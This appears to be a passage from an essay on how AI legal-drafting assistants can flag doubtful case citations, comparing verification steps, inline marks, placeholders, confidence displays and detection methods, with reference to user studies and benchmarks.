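### A checking step for one of the six cases

A good checking step should require as little reading and searching as possible. Suppose one of the litigator's six cases is *Blackwell v. Eskin*, the real decision that a defence lawyer cited for a rule it does not contain. Liu and colleagues give the citation from that filing as 916 A.2d 1123, 1128–29 (Pa. Super. Ct. 2007). An assistant that had recalled the case from memory could write:

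*Blackwell v. Eskin*: recalled from memory, opinion not opened. Cited for the rule that a defamation plaintiff must identify the exact words at issue.

1. Search for "916 A.2d 1123" on Westlaw, Lexis or CourtListener. The result should be *Blackwell v. Eskin*, Pennsylvania Superior Court, 2007. If the name is different, don't use the citation. (1 minute)
2. Read pages 1128 and 1129 and look for a sentence that requires the plaintiff to identify the words. If there is none, search the opinion for "precise", "specific" and "identify". If that also fails, don't cite the case for this rule. (3 to 5 minutes)
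3. Open the case's history on Westlaw or Lexis and check that no later court has overturned it on this point. (1 to 2 minutes)

The total is about 5 to 8 minutes. These are estimates, because none of these studies timed lawyers on such a task. The first step would succeed because the case is real and the citation is correct, but the second would expose the error. If told only to "verify this citation", she might have stopped after the first step.

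The third step, checking that a case is still "good law", is older than AI. In a notice about invented citations, Illinois Courts reminds lawyers that law schools have long taught students to do this.

If the assistant can search CourtListener, it should do the first step itself. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* describes a service that can find every citation in a block of text and compare it with a database of about 18 million, so nobody has to type in six citations one by one. The assistant should then open the opinion and give her the passage. It would find no suitable passage in *Blackwell*, and it should say so rather than offer the nearest one on the same topic.

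Six such checks would take 30 to 48 minutes of her two hours. They would remove cases that are false or clearly irrelevant, but she would still need to read the cases she keeps. In April 2026 the Oregon Court of Appeals made a similar point in *Williams v. Honl*, saying that having AI write a brief and only checking its citations afterwards "bears no resemblance to the competent practice of law" (quoted in Berman, 2026, *Cite Checking to Find Hallucinated Cases Deemed Insufficient*).

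### Sources that nobody opens

Critics of this view argue that a link can reassure people who never open it. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) argues that users who take the presence of a citation as evidence that an answer is correct lose a chance to notice that something is wrong. People do seem to read links this way. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight young AI users in the United States, one of whom said that a link makes it seem as if the system "actually went in and did research".

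Most people also don't open the links. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one, and sources made people more confident in their answers even when the AI was wrong. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 undergraduates used nine AI systems and clicked on at most about 12% of references, yet their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. That study was small and used questions such as why leaves change colour, for which few people would check a source. How often people click can also depend on how the system displays its uncertainty (*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, 2026).

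The objection is right about confidence, but there is weaker evidence that unopened links make people accept more errors. Kim and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, people who ignored the links they were given answered correctly 24.2% of the time, compared with 19.5% for people who had no links. Those who opened a link were correct 37.0% of the time, though some of that gain may be because more careful people were more likely to click. People who clicked were still wrong almost two thirds of the time, although the linked pages were real and generally accurate. Opening a page evidently isn't enough if readers have to find the relevant part themselves.

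Showing the passage avoids some of this problem, because she sees it without clicking. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed tended to prefer excerpts to bare links for this reason. The assistant should also leave out links it has not opened, since they offer the same reassurance even though it has not checked what they contain.

Some lawyers support a proposed "hyperlink rule," described in eDiscovery Today (2026), under which courts would require lawyers to link every cited opinion, statute and regulation to a reputable legal database. An article in the National Law Review argues that this adds no new duty, because lawyers must verify their authorities anyway. In Law360's *Attys Split Over Mandatory Hyperlinks To Curb Fake AI Cases*, the legal ethics specialist Tyler Maulsby questions whether the rule would stop invented cases or just burden overworked lawyers. A lawyer who finds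 each link herself will at least discover when a case doesn't exist, but she may never open links that the assistant inserts. The rule doesn't make anyone read the opinion, whoever adds the link.

### Putting the checks in order

The other main objection is that people in a hurry will skip a list of checks. Liu and colleagues cite cases in New York, Kansas and New Mexico in which lawyers told judges that lack of time was one reason they hadn't carefully checked AI-generated citations. Checking 40 citations in a brief at 5 to 8 minutes each would take between three and five and a half hours, which the litigator doesn't have.

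Better presentation may not save a professional much time if she still has to check everything. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 patients, with each section of text next to the relevant chart. The layout helped them find information, but the reviews took as long as before because the physicians were responsible for the whole report and had to verify all of it.

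The usual reply is to put the most valuable checks first. A simple rule would rank each check by:

priority = chance the item is wrong × harm if the error gets through / minutes needed to check it

In the earlier example, case F had a 60% chance of being false and case B a 3% chance. If F is one of several authorities for a point nobody disputes, and B is the only authority for her main argument, a false B might do 25 times as much harm as a false F. If both take equally long to check, B would score 0.75 (0.03 × 25) and F 0.60 (0.60 × 1), so she should check B first. She may not need to check F, because she could delete it and lose little.

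Some evidence suggests that people already think this way. In a survey of 1,000 US adults who use AI at least monthly, Warren and colleagues found that 38.9% double-check AI answers because the subject is important or high stakes. One of their interviewees said confidence information would help decide "how much research I should put in myself". In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 51% of participants reported checking outputs selectively and 38% always checking. One said they were more likely to check when a wrong answer would have a greater impact. These are self-reports, mostly from lay people with no deadline, and the high rates of reported checking are hard to reconcile with the low rates of clicking in the experiments.

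The trial in which physicians saw traffic-light ratings beside ChatGPT's recommendations is stronger evidence that professionals can use doubt about particular items. But it did not record whether they changed the order of their checks, and the ratings did not account for consequences. Some products already combine the two kinds of help. LawNext's *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report* (2025) describes one that flags missing cases and possible lack of support, and links to each citation for the lawyer who signs. None of these studies compared an ordered list with an unordered one among professionals working to a deadline.

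An ordered list also carries a risk. If the assistant is confident in a false case, it will put that case near the bottom, and the litigator may run out of time before she reaches it. She knows better than the assistant which cases her argument depends on, so she should read those however confident it is in them, and use its doubts to order the rest.

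## The view that it should change the form of the document

On this view, the assistant should put its doubts into the draft itself, at the spot where each doubtful item goes. The litigator will copy paragraphs from the assistant's reply into her brief and email the brief to a colleague, who may forward it to local counsel. A warning above the reply, such as "I have not verified these cases", can easily stay behind in the chat window, but a blank or a bracketed mark inside a sentence gets copied with the sentence. Such marks would have shown the local counsel in Delaware which authorities nobody had checked.

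Marks also make a draft look less finished. A brief with a gap in the middle of a paragraph, for example, doesn't look ready to file. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* cites earlier findings that people trust well-structured, fluent text more, whether or not it is accurate.

This is a design argument based on how lawyers handle documents. The experiments described below tested displays of confidence on a screen, and none tracked a blank or a mark from one document into another.

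### One sentence in five forms

Suppose the draft cites *Blackwell v. Eskin* for the rule that the decision does not contain. With no signal, the passage would read:

A defamation plaintiff must identify the precise words at issue. *Blackwell v. Eskin*, 916 A.2d 1123, 1128–29 (Pa. Super. Ct. 2007).

| Form | What the litigator would see | If she does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | A defamation plaintiff must identify the precise words at issue. [CITATION NEEDED: Pennsylvania appellate decision] | The brief has a visible gap |
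| Inline mark | A defamation plaintiff must identify the precise words at issue. *Blackwell v. Eskin*, 916 A.2d 1123, 1128–29 (Pa. Super. Ct. 2007) [VERIFY: recalled from memory, opinion not opened]. | The brief has a visible mark |
| Separate table | The original passage, with an entry on another page: "*Blackwell*: opinion not opened. Check that pages 1128–29 state the rule." | The citation stays in the brief, unmarked |
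| Colour by confidence | The original passage, with "1128–29" in dark red, "916 A.2d 1123" in pale red and the rest unshaded | The citation stays, and the colour may disappear |
| Export block | The original passage on screen, and a message when she tries to save it as a Word file: "1 citation unconfirmed: *Blackwell v. Eskin*" | She gets no file |

### Placeholders

*Brief Drafting*, a teaching page from the Vanderbilt AI Law Lab, recommends telling the assistant to write "[CITATION NEEDED]" wherever a case should go instead of inventing one. For each placeholder, the lawyer finds a real case, reads at least the relevant part, checks that no court has overruled it, and adds the citation in the correct format. The page suggests budgeting for a 30% saving on drafting and 20% extra for verification, but gives no data for these figures.

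A placeholder prevents the assistant from inventing a citation, but it also removes the real ones. At GPT-5.1's error rate of 6.57%, replacing all 40 citations in a brief with placeholders would remove about 37 real citations and fewer than three false ones. The litigator would then have to find 40 cases herself, which takes longer than checking cases by name.

The rule in front of the placeholder can also be wrong. In the example, the draft no longer cites *Blackwell* but still states that a plaintiff must identify the precise words. She may search for a case to fit that sentence and settle for one on roughly the same topic. The Vanderbilt page therefore tells lawyers to check the legal standards in the text as well as the citations.

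### Marks inside the sentence

Anthropic publishes open-source instructions, called skills, for legal work with Claude. One of them, Anthropic's *draft*, is for students in law school clinics who are preparing documents such as asylum applications and answers to eviction suits. It has three marks:

- "[FACT NEEDED]" for a fact missing from the case notes, such as the date a client entered the country, with a suggestion of where to find it
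- "[VERIFY]" for a legal or factual statement that someone must check before filing
- "[UNCERTAIN]" for a point on which the model is unsure

The skill also puts a banner above the draft and a checklist after it. The student must resolve each "[VERIFY]" mark by research or delete the marked text, and a supervising lawyer must approve the document before it leaves the clinic.

Anthropic describes a simpler rule for citations in its legal tools generally. A citation from a connected research tool has a tag naming the source, and one from the model's memory is marked "[verify]". If no research tool is connected, a note above the document also records that nobody has verified the sources.

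Without a research tool, all six of the litigator's cases would therefore have the same mark, which would give her no reason to doubt one more than another. But if she deletes each mark only after checking the case, the remaining marks could still show her, and anyone who receives the draft, which cases are unchecked. Before filing, she can search for "[VERIFY" to find any she has missed. Searching for a bracket alone would be less useful, because lawyers also use square brackets for changes inside quotations.

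A lawyer can easily delete the marks without doing the checks, much as the lawyers in *Leiske v. Kidd* deleted quotation marks without correcting the text. If she is in a hurry, she could remove 40 marks with one find-and-replace command. The citations would then look complete, whereas deleting a placeholder leaves a sentence with no authority. If she instead files the brief with a mark left in by mistake, she will be embarrassed but won't have misled the judge about what she checked.

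A second AI tool may also remove the marks if someone uses it to polish the draft. Kortix's *Legal Document Writer* skill has the model check that every legal assertion in a litigation document has supporting authority and that no placeholder text remains. Both checks are sensible for a finished document, but a model with no access to case law could satisfy them by filling the blank with an invented case.

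These skills are also only written instructions, which a model may not follow. In the test by Chen and colleagues, one small model hardly changed its behaviour when told not to guess citations. Ordinary software could mark every citation that did not come from a database, without relying on the model to do it.

### A separate table of unverified items

Agnostic Skills for Legal's *Brief Section Drafter*, an independent adaptation of one of Anthropic's skills, comes closest to what the litigator needs. It produces the section of the brief with marks in the text, and a separate page of notes for the reviewing partner. The notes list the authorities to check, weak arguments and open questions, and give the number of marked references to the case record. The lawyer should remove each mark only after checking the marked item.

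A table has room for reasons and checking steps that would make a paragraph unreadable. It can also put the most urgent items first, while marks in the text appear in the order of the argument. But on its own it has the same weakness as a warning at the top, since a lawyer can send the brief without it. The notes in this skill are meant to stay out of the filed brief, so they must be separate, and it makes sense to use both the table and the marks. A reviewer can then compare the two counts. If the notes list nine marked references and the draft contains six marks, someone has either checked three references or deleted their marks.

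### Colour by confidence

Colour takes up no space and can show degrees of doubt, but it disappears when someone pastes the passage as plain text or prints it in black and white. Readers also have to work out what the colour means. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of software that detects fake reviews, reports that when the software highlighted words, people often had to find the explanation for themselves, and one participant couldn't understand what the highlighting meant.

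The unshaded text may cause more trouble than the shaded text. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for estimating the uncertainty of individual passages, warns that readers may assume someone has checked all the unshaded text. It adds that the method gives its lowest uncertainty estimates to errors that a model repeats confidently each time, so the worst errors can go unshaded.

Highlighting can also make people more trusting in general. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions, and highlights on the supporting facts tended to make them believe an answer was right. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) recommended shading as one way to show where an answer came from, partly because it increased trust. Both designs highlighted support rather than doubt, so they are only indirect evidence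 about red shading on a doubtful citation.

### Confidence for the answer, each step or each word

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang tested red shading in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They recruited 275 people in the United States through an online work platform and excluded 83 who failed screening or attention checks. The remaining 192 had used language models before, and nearly all had a degree. None worked in medicine, and the paper mentions no time limit.

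Each person answered eight hard medical questions by choosing between two options, after reading an answer that GPT-4o-mini had written in advance. Four of the AI's answers were right and four were wrong. People could open links in the answer or search the web from the same page. They were divided at random into four groups of 48, and all groups saw the same answers:

- One group saw no information about confidence.
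- The whole-answer group saw a bar showing the model's stated uncertainty about its answer.
- The step group saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a percentage for each.
- The word group saw darker red shading on words with higher uncertainty. They could point at a word for its exact figure, or hide the shading below a level they chose.

The word figures came from the probability the model gave to each piece of text as it wrote. For a word made of several pieces, the researchers averaged the logarithms of the probabilities:

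uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log probability)

A word written in three pieces with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 would have an uncertainty of about 29%. This figure measures uncertainty in the model's choice of word, which may differ from the chance that the statement is false.

| Measure | No display | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
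| Matched when the AI was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Final answer was correct | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Opened a link | 55.7% | No significant drop | 31.8% | No significant drop |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | No significant drop | 24.7% | No significant drop |
| Confidence in own answer, out of 5 | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

The word display significantly increased agreement with the AI, by about six percentage points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the effects on accuracy roughly cancelled out. None of the displays significantly changed people's accuracy.

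The step display did not change how often people agreed with the AI, but it significantly reduced how often they opened links or searched. People who saw it also reported relying on the AI 74.3% of the time, compared with 67.5% without a display. Both this display and the whole-answer bar made people less confident in their own answers but did not lead them to check more.

### Why more detail can mean less checking

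Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram of steps in place of an outside check. The diagram gave arguments for and against the claim, each with a number, and studying it may have felt like verification. But the model that wrote the answer had also produced the entire diagram. Twelve people in the step group said they had not verified the answers, compared with five in the whole-answer group and four in the word group. One explained that the AI had already summarised all the key information.

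The researchers think the word display reassured people in a different way, by making the rest of the answer look sound when only a few words were red. Some participants said the shading guided their attention, while others called it "visual noise".

Colouring individual words also can't show an error like the one in *Blackwell*, where every part of the citation is correct. If the page number is red, the litigator may check it, find that the page exists and move on. The extra detail about the citation would then have distracted her from the question she needed to ask.

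The experiment can't show that detail alone caused these effects, because each level of detail had its own design. The researchers argue that this is realistic, since confidence figures for each word need a different display from a single figure for the whole answer. But a diagram may discourage people from searching, regardless of what it shows. The confidence figures may also have been inaccurate, because the researchers deliberately left current models' overconfidence largely in place. Some participants noticed that the stated certainty didn't always match the quality of an answer.

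Less checking did not make people measurably less accurate here, probably because checking hadn't helped them much. One person who reported verifying carefully by web search got half the questions right. A display that discouraged the litigator from looking up a case could do her much more harm.

### Showing people what to check next

A display can also help people decide what to do about an uncertain item. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a system that marks doubtful parts of a long answer and ranks them in a side panel. It can mark a word, a sentence, a longer passage or a possible conflict between two statements. Selecting a marked item opens a card that explains what may be wrong and suggests a next step, such as a web search.

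The system uses signals recorded while the model was writing to estimate the probability that a word, sentence or passage is factually supported. It does not look anything up. It then ranks the text by the probability that it is not supported. The researchers built this estimate from 7,059 labelled items in 150 AI answers.

Eighteen regular users of language models, aged 18 to 26 and mostly students, tested U-Lens. Each checked two AI answers on the same kind of subject (biographies, historical events or scientific explanations). They used U-Lens for one answer. For the other, they saw only a label on each sentence showing low, medium or high support. Both versions used the same method to estimate support.

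The task resembled the litigator's in that participants imagined preparing material for a teammate and not having time to check everything. They had exactly five checks for each answer, and then wrote the teammate a note about what they had checked and what was still uncertain.

| Measure | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on correct items, out of 5 | 1.75 | 0.13 |
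| Judgements that were correct after a check | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate, out of 5 | 2.75 | 3.59 |
| Mental demand, out of 7 | 5.56 | 3.94 |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one in correct judgements. U-Lens therefore clearly helped people choose what to check, but there is less evidence that it helped them reach the right conclusion. People also kept some independence, choosing the main recommended action in only 43 of 90 checks.

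The better notes matter most when one person passes a document to another. But the teammate was imaginary, so the study can't show whether a real colleague would have read the note or acted on it. U-Lens also differed from the labels in several ways, so the gain could have come from the ranking, the smaller targets or the explanations.

The participants raised the same worry about unmarked text as *SpanUQ* does. One said they would never verify a sentence that U-Lens had not marked, and another admitted to reading the unmarked parts less carefully. The results don't include how many errors people missed in those parts. A third participant said that, when not in a hurry, they would spend extra time looking for problems the system had left out. This suggests a deadline could make the system more useful but also more dangerous, because people would have less time to look beyond its list.

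### Software that will not release the draft

An export block makes the check a condition of getting the document. Some published tools apply a similar condition while the model is still drafting. Tessl's *Draft Brief* reproduces OpenAI's instructions for writing court filings with Midpage, a legal research service. The model may not cite a case until the service has analysed the opinion on the exact point in dispute. If the analysis lists that point as one the opinion does not address, the model may not cite the case for it. This should keep *Blackwell* out of the draft if the analysis is right. When the model finds no controlling authority, it must report that instead of citing a case that does not address the point.

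Other tools check the text just before it leaves the system. ClaudSkills' *Cite Check* describes a skill that compares quotations with their sources character by character before it writes a Word document. This check would catch an invented quotation, but not a real one that fails to support the argument. LexisNexis' *The Power of Agentic AI for Legal Work* promises citations "validated before they ever leave the screen". This is a marketing claim, and "validated" could mean only that the cited case exists.

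If the lawyer has to confirm each item herself, the software needs a definition of "confirmed". She can tick six boxes in a few seconds without opening an opinion. If the software accepts only cases it finds in a free database, it will block real cases that are missing from it. She can get around the block by copying the text from the screen.

The block could do the most harm close to the deadline. If the software refuses to release a brief ten minutes before it is due because it can't find a case that does exist, the delay may harm the client more than a doubtful citation would. A safer design would let the lawyer export the brief at any time but mark every item she had not confirmed "[VERIFY]". Thomson Reuters (2026) takes another approach with Westlaw Brief Builder, in which the lawyer reviews the authorities as the brief develops. If lawyers use it that way, fewer checks should be left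 for the last half hour.

### A blank that someone has to fill

When an assistant can't verify a citation, it can leave a placeholder in the brief for the litigator to fill in. If it instead includes the citation with a confidence level, the citation stays in the brief unless she removes it. The difference matters most for the items she doesn't get to.

Suppose she has time to check four of her six cases, and each has a 6.57% chance of being false. With a confidence display, the other two stay in the brief, and if errors are independent there is about a 13% chance that at least one of them is false. With placeholders, those two places stay empty until she has found and checked a case for each. She would file with four authorities and probably lose two real ones. This is the same trade as withholding individual cases, except that the gap is now in the document, where a colleague can see it.

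A placeholder doesn't guarantee that she fills it properly. She could ask another chatbot for a case, or trust an AI-written summary like those on some of the services Hersh named. The assistant could make this harder by asking for something that only the opinion contains:

A defamation plaintiff must identify the precise words at issue. *Blackwell v. Eskin*, [CITATION NEEDED] [SENTENCE FROM THE OPINION THAT STATES THIS RULE].

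This keeps the case name, so she has somewhere to start. Software could also compare the pasted sentence with the opinion wherever the opinion's text is available to it. This is a design proposal, and it would take more of her two hours than a coloured citation would. But if she opened *Blackwell* to fill the second blank, she would find no such sentence to paste.

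## Whether the system can tell which items are unreliable

An assistant that withholds, hedges, prioritizes its checks or leaves placeholders must first identify the doubtful items. A developer can use the probabilities the model gave its words, ask the model how sure it is, or compare several answers to the same request. The developer can also look each item up in an outside record, which is the only one of these methods that adds information no model produced.

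### Word probabilities

The experiment with red shading averaged the probabilities of the pieces in each word. Developers can also average them over a whole answer, on a logarithmic scale, to get a confidence score. This average can hide a low probability on the one piece that matters. Suppose a citation has ten pieces, nine with a probability of 0.99 and a page number with 0.4. The citation still scores about 0.90. A low probability can also be harmless, because a model may split its probability between two wordings that mean the same thing.

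*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well these figures expose errors. The researchers put 22,267 general knowledge questions to five pairs of open models and counted the wrong answers that scored at least 0.95. One model in each pair had only learned to predict text, and the other had also gone through post-training.

The models without post-training each gave between 38 and 104 wrong answers with scores above 0.95. Their post-trained versions each gave between 560 and 2,061, which is 10 to 35 times as many. For Qwen3-8B, the number rose from 50 to 1,768. That model also gave more right answers with scores above 0.95 after post-training, but the share of wrong answers a developer would get by accepting everything above that score still rose from about 2.6% to 25.6%.

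These were fairly small models answering trivia, so the percentages may not apply to a leading model citing cases. But professionals use post-trained models, and the result shows that a high word probability from such a model can be a poor reason to skip a check.

### Stated confidence

Commercial services often don't release word probabilities, so many developers ask the model for a number instead. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, did this with 15 models and 200 multiple-choice questions. Some questions were nearly impossible to answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The researchers used the Brier score:

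Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the confidence attached to an answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Random guesses among four options, each given with 25% confidence, would average 0.1875.

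Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as a human tester who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models, had the worst score, 0.367. Some models can therefore state a useful confidence, but a developer has to test the particular model.

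Results on legal citations are worse. In Alrajeh's test of data protection law, 91.1% of the false citations had a stated confidence of at least 0.8. Confidence averaged 0.95 for correct responses and 0.84 for incorrect ones, but the two groups overlapped so much that no cut-off could separate them without rejecting most of the correct responses.

Demir found the same overconfidence in a pilot with GPT-6 Luna. When the model had to choose a court's holding and none of the options was right, it averaged 0.91 confidence in its wrong choices. The confidence figures were still somewhat useful, since rejecting every answer below 0.90 reduced the wrong choices about as much as having a second model veto doubtful answers. But a developer can only find such a cut-off by testing the model on items with known answers.

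A model generates its stated confidence as text, like the rest of its answer, so the figure may not match the probabilities it assigns to its words. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared the two on the same questions and found that stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher.

### Agreement across repeated answers

A model's answer should be more likely to change between repeated requests if it is a guess than if the model has learned it. Software can therefore send the same request several times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and measure how spread out they are. Researchers call one such measure "semantic entropy".

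In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal (2023) applied the idea to books and articles by asking a model several times who wrote each work it had cited. Models often named different authors each time if the work was invented, and often named the right ones if it was real. Comparing the answers exposed many invented works without any lookup.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested agreement on a much larger scale. Naser asked ten models for academic references, repeating each request three times, and looked up the results in three scholarly databases.

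| How often the reference appeared | Share that matched a real publication |
|---|---|
| In one of a model's three runs | 28.6% |
| In two or three of a model's runs | 88.9% |
| From one model only | 16.5% |
| From two models | 87.4% |
| From three or more models | 95.6% |

Agreement across runs is therefore a strong signal that a reference is real, but a filter based on it also removes real references. More than a quarter of the references that appeared in only one run were real. *GhostCite* (2026) found that the references that recur most often are well-known papers. If the same holds for case law, the filter would tend to keep the landmark decisions the litigator already knows and remove the obscure ones she needs.

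A model can also repeat the same mistake. Huang and colleagues took the post-trained models' high-scoring wrong answers and asked each question ten more times. In 68.4% of cases, the model kept giving the same false name. Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 for models without post-training and 0.51, almost chance, for post-trained ones. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found a milder version of the problem, with one small model giving identical answers in all ten runs for about 12% of its hallucinations.

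The 68.4% figure is so high partly because it covers only errors the models made with near certainty. The type of answer probably also matters. An invented reference has a title, authors, a journal and a year, any of which can change between runs, while a one-word answer has much less that can change. Agreement between runs may therefore be a better test of a full reference than of a single dose or date. For any type of item, it can't detect a misreading that the model repeats every time, such as the rule wrongly attributed to *Blackwell*.

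### Signs of doubt inside the model

Researchers who can see a model's internal calculations can look for signs of doubt that don't appear in its answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten open models on answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions had no known answer, and others came with documents that lacked the necessary information.

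Just before a model wrote its first word, the researchers compared its score for the likeliest way to begin an answer, such as "According to", with its score for the likeliest way to begin an abstention, such as "Unsure":

margin = score of the best answering word − score of the best abstaining word

A positive margin means the model is about to answer, and in 97.6% of cases the sign of the margin matched what the model then did. Margins were usually lower for unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models carried information about which questions they couldn't answer. But the margin was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

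To find out why, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each part of the network. They trained the gates to widen the gap between answerable and unanswerable questions, and noted which parts had to stay on or off. In a typical model, only about 5% of the parts mattered, which the researchers call the commit-abstain circuit. The push towards answering builds up through the earlier layers. Most of the push towards abstaining comes in roughly the last fifth of the network, and it is often too weak to reverse the decision to answer.

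Strengthening the abstaining parts cut answers to unanswerable questions from about 30% to 20%, but raised wrongful abstentions from 32% to about 42%. A small separate program that read the circuit's activity did better. It made the right decision 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more than the margin alone, and cut wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%.

This is good evidence that a model can represent uncertainty about an answer and still give it. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that models contain well-calibrated information about their accuracy, but that their stated confidence did not match it.

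The study by Nguyen and colleagues is weaker evidence about invented cases, because it did not cover wrong answers to answerable questions. The litigator's request is answerable, since suitable cases probably exist, but the model may not know them. For errors of this kind, Huang and colleagues found that confident wrong answers followed almost the same course inside the models as confident right ones through most of the layers, which leaves much less for a detector to use. A general truthfulness detector also failed on citations in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), with an AUROC of 0.434. A law firm that rents a commercial model usually can't see the model's internal calculations.

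### Choosing a holding when none is right

Demir's main study tested whether models can detect that the right authority is missing. He used CaseHOLD, a set of passages from US court opinions. Each passage cites a case, but the court's short description of that case's holding has been removed, and the model has to pick it from five options. He added a sixth option, that none of the holdings was right. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, he replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, which made the sixth option correct.

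He compared six ordinary text-generating models with four "decision models", a type that first appeared in September 2026. A decision model returns a probability for each option instead of writing an answer.

One passage concerned a court that declined to introduce a remedy that looked fairer in hindsight. When the correct holding was removed from the options, all six text-generating models chose a holding about a claim not raised in time. Three of the four decision models chose "none".

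| Model | Type | Chose a holding when none was right | Abstained when the right holding was there | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% | 63.9% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% | 73.6% |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% | 73.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 60.8% | 9.5% | 58.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Text | 37.8% | 4.2% | 78.4% |
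| GLM 5.3 Flash | Text | 61.6% | 7.0% | 60.8% |
| Mistral Small 2603 | Text | 65.1% | 7.7% | 57.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Text | 67.1% | 2.8% | 62.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Text | 81.1% | 2.6% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Text | 85.6% | 2.1% | 50.1% |

Jev was the most cautious, but it also abstained on about one in four items that had a right answer. Gemini chose a wrong holding somewhat more often than Jev but abstained wrongly much less often, so for many purposes it was the better model. Decision models have the advantage that a firm can set its own cut-off on the probability of "none". That probability separated items with a right answer from those without one with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.89. Decision models are also very cheap. On the original five-option task, pplx-decider was as accurate as Gemini at about one fifty-fifth of the cost.

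That makes it practical to get a second opinion on every answer. Demir tested 3,720 of the items, accepting Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider chose the same option and sending the rest to a person. The table gives the results per 1,000 items.

| Result | Gemini alone | Gemini and pplx-decider must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong citations | 184 | 94 |
| Unnecessary reviews | 30 | 127 |

The rule avoided 90 wrong citations but added 97 reviews, about 1.1 for each error avoided. It is therefore worth using if a wrong citation does even slightly more harm than an unnecessary lookup, which is surely true of a court filing. The lawyer would have more than 127 items to review, though, because Demir counted a review only when the right holding was among the options. The lawyer would also have to check the items that the rule correctly stopped.

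A more cautious system sends more items to a person for review. When Demir counted a wrong citation as ten times as bad as an unnecessary review, the best policy for most pairs of models sent over half of the items to a person and cut wrong citations to about 2% or less. The cut-off rule for withholding a case involves the same trade-off.

Many firms can't send client documents to an outside service, so Demir trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate Jev's probabilities on a single workstation. The model closely matched Jev in accuracy and caution.

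The percentages will differ in practice. Nearly a third of the items were designed to have no right answer, and the text-generating models were mostly cheap, fast versions running with little or no reasoning. An answer chosen from five holdings is also easier to check than a response to an open request for six cases. The finding most likely to carry over is that two different models often disagree on the items that one of them gets wrong.

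### Looking the item up

To look up a citation, software has to find it in the text, split it into parts, search a database, compare the record it finds with the citation, and decide whether they match. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that current tools for academic references make mistakes in extracting citations and have trouble with inconsistent records and gaps in the databases.

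It is not always clear whether a reference is invented, because people and models both make mistakes when writing references. Naser scored each match from 0 to 100 and treated anything below 80 as hallucinated. By that standard, GPT-4o-mini invented 45.3% of its references, compared with 16.7% at a cut-off of 65. A web search confirmed that 71 of 75 sampled references scoring between the two cut-offs were real works, so the extra references flagged by the stricter cut-off were mostly real works with faulty details.

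A tool can add a middle category for references it cannot classify as real or fabricated. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) sorted references into existing, fabricated and unresolved. In a check of the labels, 97% of the "existing" ones and 88% of the "fabricated" ones were correct. The unresolved group was mixed, and 16 of its references turned out to be fabricated. Professionals can use an "unresolved" label if it comes with another place to check.

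Once software has found the right record, it should copy the reference directly from it. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found that five models released this year fabricated the reference in 35.3% of responses and got every detail right in only 31.8%. It recommends that retrieval supply the full record so that the model doesn't have to fill in missing details.

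Alrajeh recommends looking up every article number in the official text before showing it to the user. This would help, but the software would have to do more than confirm that the article exists, because the models in that test often cited a real article on the wrong subject. Of their wrong answers to answerable questions about the Saudi law, 40% cited an article within three of the correct one.

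### Finding errors in a brief

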